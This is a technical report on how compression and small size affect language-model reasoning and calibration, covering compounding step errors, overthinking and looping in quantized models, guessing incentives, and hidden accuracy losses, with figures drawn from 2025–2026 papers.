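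## How errors build up over a chain of reasoning

A mistake in one step of a calculation usually spoils every later step that depends on it. A model can therefore get almost every step right and still get most long problems wrong, which helps to explain why compression reduces accuracy only slightly on school arithmetic but substantially on competition mathematics. Some compressed models also repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and some reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one.

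### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 1% |

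Over 50 steps, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and a model with 98 per cent accuracy succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest chain that the model can complete at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

By this formula, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time has a one-in-two chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. The length rises to about 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that short-question tests understate progress, because a one-point gain in accuracy per step looks trivial except on long tasks.

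Small losses of accuracy from compression also compound over many steps. If rounding the weights lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99.5 to 99 per cent, a test of single steps would hardly show the loss, but the success rate over 50 steps would fall from 78 to 61 per cent.

Real reasoning doesn't meet the formula's assumptions, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Models sometimes correct their mistakes. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step corrects half of its mistakes, it does as well as one with 99.5 per cent accuracy that corrects none. Mistakes also cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and has 98 per cent accuracy per step on the rest. Its average is still 99 per cent, but it solves 68 per cent of 50-step problems instead of the 61 per cent the formula predicts. But one mistake can also make the next more likely,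 and then the formula is too optimistic. The formula shows why small losses in accuracy matter, but it is a poor way to predict a particular model's score.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn of the conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to give the new total without a reasoning trace. The models tested were Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

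All but the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, the 32B Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it were right on at most 95.5 per cent of turns, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more steps. Their advantage could not have come from knowing more facts, since Sinha and colleagues supplied all the facts, and each step was as easy as the last. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

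Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. The scoring compared each new total with the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong. To test whether the decline came from the longer text or from the models' own earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with more of them.

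Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace were as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software removed old traces from the conversation. Deleting the history also helped models without traces, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

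This evidence favours reasoning models for long jobs, but the experiment placed the mistakes in earlier turns, and a model also reads its own mistakes in the trace it is currently writing. The researchers also did not test compressed models. If compression causes more mistakes per step, then in a model that answers directly, self-conditioning should make the loss larger than pⁿ predicts, but this is an inference from the two findings together.

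Writing out the steps also lets a model do much more in a single turn. Without a trace, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could reliably add more than six of the listed numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a trace, could add over 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176, the most of any model in the 2025 test. Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

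### When most of the parts are right

Scores for individual parts of an answer can hide complete failure on the whole. The clearest example comes from small puzzle solvers that are not language models. In *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?*, Jim, Kolawole and colleagues (2026) compressed the Tiny Recursive Model. This model has about 7 million parameters and solves a puzzle by repeatedly running the same small network over its internal state. One of its tasks is to find the route through a maze on a grid of 900 cells, and the solution counts only if every cell is right.

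After the researchers removed 25 per cent of the network's structure, it still got 86.4 per cent of the cells right but solved no mazes. A smaller model distilled from the original got 87.3 per cent of cells right, and a version with a form of attention that needs less computation got 87.5 per cent, but neither solved any mazes.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a model that copied the walls and open squares and left out the route would also get most cells right. Three very different changes all ended within about one percentage point of one another, which is suspicious. Copying is a plausible explanation, though the study did not test it. Jim and colleagues point to a cause in the training, which rewards each cell separately, so it gives no extra credit for a route that connects.

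The unpruned model, by contrast, solves more mazes than the formula predicts. Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) report in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* that it gets 99.5 per cent of cells right and solves 86.8 per cent of mazes. If errors were independent across the 900 cells of a maze, it would solve only about 1 per cent (0.995^900 ≈ 0.011). The errors must therefore be concentrated in the 13.2 per cent of mazes it fails, which have an average of about 34 wrong cells each.

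A score for individual fields in a form has the same ambiguity. Suppose a model extracts 98 per cent of fields correctly from 20-field forms. If the mistakes fell at random, about 67 per cent of the forms would be fully correct. If they were concentrated in as few forms as possible, 98 per cent would be. Only a count of fully correct forms can distinguish the two cases.

Jim and colleagues assumed that rounding errors grow each time the network runs over its own state. In a follow-up study, they tested 33 looped models and found that this assumption is usually wrong. In most of them, the internal state settles as the loops continue. Because the rounding error is the same in every loop, it shifts the point where the state settles but doesn't push it further each time. The study's title compares the state to a ball in a bowl, which still comes to rest if the bowl is tilted, but in a different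 place.

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, solved 42 of 100 GSM8K problems at full precision but only 3 with 3-bit weights. When Kolawole and colleagues ran the second half of its loops at full precision, it solved 40. The same fix did not help Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose state does not settle and which scored zero with or without it.

However, a settled state is not evidence that the answer is right. One language model failed completely after compression, yet its state settled 481 times more precisely than the original model's, so a check for settling would have passed it.

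The puzzle results cannot show how much a compressed language model will lose. Jim and colleagues note that they had no ordinary language model of the same size for comparison, so the losses might come from the looping or from having so few parameters.

### Right answers found and then lost

In ordinary reasoning models, compression can change the number of steps as well as the accuracy of each one. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, 2026) compressed four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the 32B model QwQ, then measured the length of their traces. In the most extreme case, the 1.5B Qwen distil with 3-bit AWQ weights, the score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent and the average trace grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

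One question was what the largest eight-digit binary number equals in base 10. The full-precision model added up the powers of two, gave 255 and stopped after about 1,100 tokens. The compressed model also reached 255, but then wrote "Wait", considered whether "eight-digit" might refer to base 10, tried several other readings and never finished.

To find out how common this was, the researchers sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers into four types. In an overthinking error, the trace reaches the correct solution but the model does not keep it as the final answer. A logical error starts from a wrong plan or a misunderstanding of the problem. An arithmetic error is a wrong calculation within a correct plan. The fourth type covers all other errors, including formatting faults and invented conditions. The researchers labelled some of the errors by hand and used GPT-5 to label the rest, after adjusting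 its instructions until its labels matched the human ones more than 95 per cent of the time.

| 1.5B Qwen distil on MATH-500 | All errors | Overthinking | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72 | 19 | 53 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 103 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and stored results, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 126 |

With AWQ, the model had reached the right answer before giving a wrong one in 139 of the 265 errors (52 per cent). In an online summary of the paper, Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the model "isn't losing its math" and that arithmetic and logical errors "stay roughly flat". This is hard to reconcile with their own counts, in which errors other than overthinking rose from 53 to 126 with AWQ and roughly doubled with GPTQ and FlatQuant. Arithmetic and logical errors could have stayed flat under AWQ only if nearly all of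 the 73 additional errors were of other kinds, such as formatting faults or invented conditions.

The overthinking explanation fits GPTQ worst. GPTQ added 70 errors, 20 of which were overthinking, and overthinking's share of all errors rose only from 26 to 27 per cent. A very long trace is also more likely to include the right answer among several candidates, so in some of AWQ's 139 cases the model may not have properly worked out the solution. Overthinking is a large part of the damage in one badly compressed small model, but the model also became worse at mathematics.

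### Why "wait" becomes more likely

The longer traces result from how a model chooses its next token. It gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Sometimes one token is far more likely than the rest, such as the digit that completes a sum, and sometimes several are almost equally likely.

Suppose a model is about to write either "So" or "Wait", and "So" scores 0.2 higher. The probability of "Wait" is then 45 per cent. If rounding the weights shifts the scores by 0.3 in favour of "Wait", its probability rises to 52 per cent. Where the right digit scores 7 higher than a wrong one, the same shift raises the wrong digit's probability only from 0.09 to 0.12 per cent. The shift therefore affects the direction of the reasoning far more than the digits.

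Lotfi and colleagues found this pattern when they gave the full-precision and 3-bit AWQ models the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured disagreement with the KL divergence, which is the sum over all possible next tokens of P × log(P/Q), where P is the full-precision model's probability for a token and Q is the compressed model's. It is zero when the two models agree. The models disagreed most where the compressed model then wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. Disagreement also tended to be higher where the full-precision model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

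To test whether these words cause wrong answers or only correlate with them, the researchers chose 50 words and word forms that express hesitation or a change of direction and suppressed them by subtracting a fixed amount from their scores at every step. Across six compressed versions of the 1.5B model and five tests, this shortened the traces by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the amount subtracted, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Suppressing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Suppressing 50 tokens on which the two models agreed, mostly mathematical symbols and digits, made traces up to 41 per cent longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. When the researchers made the hesitation words more likely instead, traces became up to five times as long and accuracy fell by as much as 34 points.

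For the 3-bit AWQ version on MATH-500, suppressing hesitation words cut overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and raised the score from 47.0 to 61.2 per cent. This is evidence that hesitation words are a cause of overthinking. Suppressing them did not reduce the other types of error, which went from 126 to 136, and the model was still 24 points below its original score.

The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lotfi and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the best of eight suppression strengths for each model and to measure its accuracy. Suppression also helped the full-precision models, by 0.8 to 3.4 points on average. Reasoning models overthink even without compression, as Sui and colleagues' survey had already described, and heavy rounding makes it worse.

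### Two-bit models that loop

The failures are more severe with 2-bit weights. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) ran the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 on nine tests of mathematics, science and common sense, allowing about 32,000 tokens per answer. They recorded whether the model closed its reasoning trace, when an answer first appeared and whether the text went into a loop, which they defined as the same sequence of 20 tokens appearing at least four times within the last 1,024 tokens.

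They distinguish two kinds of looping failure. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before it has produced any answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer but keeps checking, revising or restating it. This is close to what Lotfi and colleagues call overthinking, except that the answer in a commitment failure can be wrong.

The effect of 2-bit weights depended on the model and the task, so the researchers sorted the model-task combinations into four regimes. For each regime, the table shows the average accuracy and the share of traces that the 2-bit model closed. The text below explains the two remedies in the last column.

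| Regime | Example | 16 bits | 2 bits | Traces closed | 2 bits with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bit-stable | 32B on school arithmetic | 95.3 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Precision-sensitive | 32B on common sense | 87.0 | 79.7 | 99.2 | 80.2 |
| Process-degraded | 32B on MATH-500 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 73.4 |
| Collapse | 8B on MATH-500 | 73.8 | 17.0 | 40.5 | 56.2 |

The same test can fall into different regimes for different models. On GSM8K, the 32B model lost 2.5 points and closed nearly every reasoning trace, while the 8B model fell from 96.1 to 52.7 and closed only 27 per cent.

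In the first remedy, the full-precision model writes a short plan, which the 2-bit model carries out. The second, called loop rescue, monitors the text for repetition. If an answer appeared before the loop began, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, the full-precision model solves the problem from the beginning.

Planning raised the 32B model's score on MATH-500 from 65.0 to 80.6, and both remedies together raised it to 87.2, compared with 93.0 at full precision. For the 8B model on the same test, loop rescue alone raised the score from 17.2 to 74.2. That gain is little evidence of the 2-bit model's own ability, since Alimaskina and colleagues attribute the shorter traces in the collapse regime mostly to the full-precision model taking over. In that regime, the combined system was only about 9 per cent faster than the full-precision model alone. It also needs both sets of weights,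 so it doesn't suit a laptop that can hold only the compressed set.

Neither the plan nor the loop detector helped much in the precision-sensitive regime, where the average gain was less than half a point. Both remedies correct disorderly traces, but in this regime the model got more answers wrong in traces that were orderly and ended normally.

Long traces can also cancel the speed gained from compression. In the process-degraded regime, the average trace grew from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens. For a single user, the 2-bit models took more than four times as long as the full-precision models to finish the same tests, although they produced each token faster. Evaluations that cut off every answer at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens hide much of this slowdown.

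Organisations may prefer to run models with no randomness because it makes outputs repeatable, but this setting can increase looping. With no randomness, the 2-bit 32B model looped in 28.8 per cent of its MATH-500 traces, compared with 18.0 per cent at the recommended setting, and its accuracy was 60.6 per cent instead of 65.0 per cent.

### Visible and invisible failures

These types of error affect users differently. When a model loops or stops without an answer, the user can see that it failed and can try again or do the work by hand. The user gets no such sign when a model gives a complete solution with one wrong step.

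*Quantization Meets Reasoning*, by Li, Su and colleagues (2025), describes the less visible kind of error. According to Alimaskina and colleagues' summary, low-bit models may keep the general idea of a solution but become more prone to local mistakes. Jim and colleagues cite the same paper for early mistakes that affect later steps.

| Error type | What happens in the trace | What the reader receives |
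|---|---|---|
| Path-finding failure | The text repeats before any answer appears | Usually no answer |
| Commitment failure | An answer appears, but the trace continues | An unfinished text, or a late answer |
| Overthinking | The right answer appears and the model drops it | No final answer, or a wrong one |
| Logical error | The plan is wrong from early on | A complete but wrong solution |
| Arithmetic or other local error | The plan is right and one step is wrong | A complete but wrong solution |

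Whether a reader can spot overthinking depends on how much of the model's reasoning they see. Suppose a model works out the software invoice from the beginning of this report and reaches the correct total of £583.20. It then writes "Wait, perhaps the discount applies only from the eleventh licence", recalculates and gives £637.20. The correct total is still in the trace, but someone who sees only the last line will miss it.

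Alimaskina and colleagues' figures show that even heavily compressed models sometimes finish their reasoning and give a wrong answer, rather than failing visibly. Subtracting the share of right answers from the share of closed traces gives the minimum share of answers that were finished and wrong. The table shows this calculation for the 2-bit 32B model.

| Test | Right, 2 bits | Traces closed, 2 bits | Closed but wrong, at least | All wrong answers, 16 bits |
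|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 73.4 | 99.9 | 26.5 | 21.1 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 77.5 | 98.0 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| MATH-500 | 65.0 | 84.2 | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 80.8 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

On all five tests, the compressed model gave more wrong answers in finished traces alone than the original gave in total. Discarding every unfinished trace would help only a little. On MATH-500, it would raise accuracy from 65 per cent to at most 77 per cent of the remaining answers, well below the original's 93 per cent. The 8B model's failures on MATH-500 were mostly easy to detect, because it left 76 per cent of its traces unfinished.

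Unfinished traces become rare at 4 bits, but the additional mistakes remain. Alimaskina and colleagues also ran the 8B Qwen3 in NVFP4, a format that uses 4 bits for both weights and activations. The model finished every trace, but its average accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.9 per cent.

Trace length is an equally unreliable warning. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests, 3-bit AWQ weights reduced the 8B Llama distil's score on AIME competition mathematics problems from 44.4 to 12.2 per cent, while its average trace grew by less than 2 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the model lost 13 points and its traces became slightly shorter. Average length would not have revealed either drop, although an average can hide a few very long traces.

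Software can also hide a failure that a reader would notice. The program Alimaskina and colleagues used to score the mathematics tests looked for an answer in the marked box and, if there was none, took the last number in the text. That rule is reasonable for marking thousands of test answers. But if a business system used it on an invoice and the model's output fell into an endless loop, the system would put a number from the loop in the payment field, where it would look like any other total.

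## Why wrong answers come with confidence

Language models make confident errors largely because of how developers train and test them. Most scoring gives points for right answers and none for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Small models have more gaps in their knowledge, so they have more occasions to guess. It is less clear whether they are also worse at judging their own answers. Compression can also turn right answers into wrong ones while barely changing the average score.

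### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Two models each know 60 of the answers. The first leaves the other 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The second model ranks higher, with 64 points to the first model's 60, despite its 36 wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put this incentive at the centre of their 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. The same incentive can enter training, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, explain. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the reward is typically +1 for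 a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If "I don't know" also earns −1, the model loses nothing by guessing. (If it earned 0, guessing would pay only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.)

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The test announces a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, so the expected score from answering is:

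p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70 per cent it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The table shows the expected score from answering at other thresholds.

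| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With t = 0.75, the guessing model in the first example would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the abstaining model would still score 60. Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, already deduct points for errors, which is why Qwen3.5 27B could score −42 on it.

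The incentive to guess applies to models of every size, but a model that knows less will guess more often. Suppose two models guess whenever they don't know an answer, and one guess in ten is right. If the large model knows 80 of 100 answers and the small one knows 40, the large one makes 18 confident errors and the small one makes 54, three times as many.

### How training affects calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

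ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 80 per cent confidence and gets 350 of them right (70 per cent). It gives another 500 with 30 per cent confidence and gets 100 right (20 per cent). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. ECE measures neither accuracy nor the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model that is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25 per cent confidence has a perfect ECE of zero.

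*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ECE to compare base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers tested three model families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For the first two columns, they took the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to each option. For the last column, they asked the tuned model to state its confidence as a percentage.

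| Model | Base, token probability | Tuned, token probability | Tuned, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised the token-probability expected calibration error by 0.13. Using the chat format added another 0.03 to the error. This fits the incentive argument, since calibration worsened in the later training, but doesn't prove it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence for a different cause, which is that the models that score answers during this training tend to give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct.

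### Are small models more overconfident?

When confidence was measured by token probability, the smaller tuned model had the higher ECE in all three families. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, ECE differed little between sizes for Qwen and Gemma, and the larger Qwen was slightly worse than the smaller one. The ECE for stated percentages was high partly because the researchers asked each model about all four options separately, so only a quarter of the answers it rated were right. A model that claimed 95 per cent confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.70, and both Qwen models and both Gemma models came close to that. Their stated percentages were therefore of little use for identifying the right option, at either size.

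A model's overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current age, and predicts their age at death. It then states how likely its prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. US life tables supply the correct probability.

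For the 1-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2 per cent, while the true probability was 9.6 per cent. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. Accuracy rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. A model whose confidence follows accuracy only loosely will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this hard-easy effect in people.

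Given this effect, we might expect a small model to be more overconfident than a large one on the same task, because more of the questions are hard for it. The results for the two Llama models are mixed, though. On LifeEval, the larger model was more overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B's reported confidence was 59.9 per cent and its score was 48.4 per cent, a gap of 11.5 points, while the 70B model's figures were 72.0 and 53.5, a gap of 18.5. On two easier sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the 8B scored highly and was underconfident. Michael and colleagues attribute this exception to the 8B model's size, but two models from one family are too few to establish how size affects overconfidence.

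On LifeEval, the stated confidence of the study's five reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the reasoning models were also large commercial or open models from different makers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reasoning trace.

### Answering questions that have no answer

A model can also be overconfident by answering when it should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. Some of their questions had no known answer, some asked about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

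They measured whether the model would answer or abstain before it wrote anything. They took 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear", and compared their highest first-token score with the highest among all other tokens. If no abstention token scored higher than the best of the other tokens, they counted the model as committing to an answer. This classification matched what the model went on to write in 97.6 per cent of cases.

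The false commitment rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model leaned towards answering. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it leaned towards declining. The table gives averages over the three kinds of question, in per cent, with the smaller model first.

| Family and sizes | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 34.4 → 10.7 | 26.9 → 45.4 |
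| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 41.1 → 26.3 | 24.8 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 31.5 → 20.8 | 38.9 → 45.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3B and 14B | 23.7 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 9.4 |
| Phi-4, 4B and 14B | 32.2 → 16.2 | 21.3 → 36.7 |

The larger model had a lower false commitment rate than the smaller one in every family except Ministral. But the larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models also declined more questions that they could have answered, while the larger Ministral declined far fewer. Only the larger Gemma improved on both measures. Part of the difference in false commitment therefore comes from how readily each model abstains.

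A fairer comparison ignores each model's threshold for answering and measures how well its scores separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the probability that a model leans more strongly towards answering an answerable question than an unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger model did better in all five families, with gains of about 0.05 to 0.13. In Ministral, the figure rose from 0.82 to 0.88.

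The study also suggests why models answer anyway. Each layer contains several components that add to the scores for the next token. The researchers found that a small group of these components, a median of 5.2 per cent of the total, strongly affected whether the model answered or abstained. Components favouring an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those favouring abstention tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention components, false commitments fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but false abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent.

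A small separate program that read the activity of these components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points over the models' own choices, and cut false abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The models' outputs therefore did not fully reflect the useful information inside the models about whether a question was answerable.

These rates do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered date, where a small model's gaps in knowledge matter most. On the evidence here, small models are usually worse than larger ones at recognising which questions they can answer, and their token probabilities are less reliable. Their stated confidence isn't consistently more inflated. They make more confident errors at least partly because they are wrong more often.

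### Longer reasoning and a model's own answers

A reasoning trace can help a model work out a sum, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Someone's birthday, for example, doesn't follow from anything else in the question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models factual questions without access to documents or the internet and varied how long they reasoned. For most models, longer reasoning did not reliably produce more right answers. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed.

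Several models, however, gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning mainly made gpt-oss-20b more likely to answer, as 95 per cent of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer after a shorter reasoning trace.

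The reasoning traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest how a model comes to state a wrong answer confidently. In one example, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure", and gave the wrong year as its answer. Across the SimpleQA errors, the wrong answer first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the trace at low reasoning effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort. It then tended to recur, often with more invented details.

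Grok-3 mini and a 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often. The other small models in the study, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, showed no consistent change. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the small models' reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever they were about to stop, but the OpenAI models have a built-in setting for reasoning effort. The results for the two groups are therefore not directly comparable.

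When a user asks a model whether it is sure, the reply may be biased. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was right. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier message in one version and as a message from the user in the other, with nothing else of substance changed. The researchers chose the answers, so the models had not necessarily preferred them.

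All six models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own. Confidence rose by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, the increase ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B, so this bias does not simply shrink as models grow. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases.

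### New errors behind a stable average

A compressed model can be almost as accurate as the original and still get questions wrong that the original got right. The invented example below shows a model's answers to 1,000 questions before and after compression.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 195 | 65 | 260 |
| Wrong before | 55 | 685 | 740 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

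The compressed model gets 65 of the original's 260 right answers wrong, a quarter of the total. It also correctly answers 55 questions that the original got wrong, so accuracy falls only from 26 to 25 per cent. An organisation that had checked the original's right answers and then installed the compressed version could discover the 65 new errors only by comparing the two versions question by question.

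The proportions in the example resemble real results. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One test was PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. The uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B got 26.0 per cent right. The table shows how many of those right answers it lost under three mild forms of compression, and its median confidence in the wrong answers that replaced them.

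| Compression | Right answers lost | Median confidence, obscure to well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 22.3% | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 30% of weights pruned, Wanda | 22.6% | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed, ShortGPT | 35.0% | 0.46 to 0.51 |

(The paper's formula divides the losses by all questions, but a model that got 26 per cent right could not have lost 35 per cent of all questions. The percentages must refer to the answers that were right before.)

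Across all three models, the mildest setting of each compression method lost between 7.5 and 56.5 per cent of the original model's correct PopQA answers. The highest loss came from AQLM, a 4-bit method, on the Llama model. A 4-bit model can therefore lose a fifth of the original's correct answers or more than half, depending on how it was compressed.

Confidence of 0.46 to 0.60 is moderate. Wu, Li and colleagues calculated it from the probability of each token in the answer; the model did not state it to the user. They used a geometric mean so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. For example, an answer with two tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They then used a fifth of the questions to rescale these scores to match how often the model was right.

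After that rescaling, about four in ten answers with a score of 0.6 should be wrong, so wrong answers at this level are not evidence of poor calibration. But a model that gets about a quarter of the questions right should have an average rescaled score of about 0.25. The newly wrong answers scored about twice that, so someone who used the scores to review only the least confident answers would probably miss many of them. A user who sees only the text gets a plain statement of the wrong fact, with no score.

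Compression erased well-known facts as well as obscure ones. Removing 5 per cent of its layers made the Llama model lose 19 per cent of its right answers about the least popular subjects and 38 to 40 per cent of those about more popular ones. This pattern was much weaker on a second test, so it is not a rule for deciding which facts to check. But it does mean that checking a few well-known facts is a poor test of whether compression has left a model's knowledge intact.

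Averages can hide other changes in the same way. The researchers also measured how often the Llama model preferred a stereotyped link between a job and a pronoun. With one 3-bit method, the preference rose by about 6 points for male pronouns and fell by about 4 for female ones, and the overall figure barely moved.

### Why calibration can seem to improve as a model fails

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell after compression in 100 of 105 comparisons on PopQA. A lower ECE does not necessarily mean that a compressed model is more reliable, since some of the largest improvements came from models that had almost stopped working.

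The model in the earlier example got 450 of 1,000 questions right and had an ECE of 0.10. If severe compression left it with only 10 right answers and 3 per cent confidence in every answer, its accuracy would be 1 per cent and its ECE would be 0.02. The model would be useless, even though its calibration error had fallen to a fifth of what it was.

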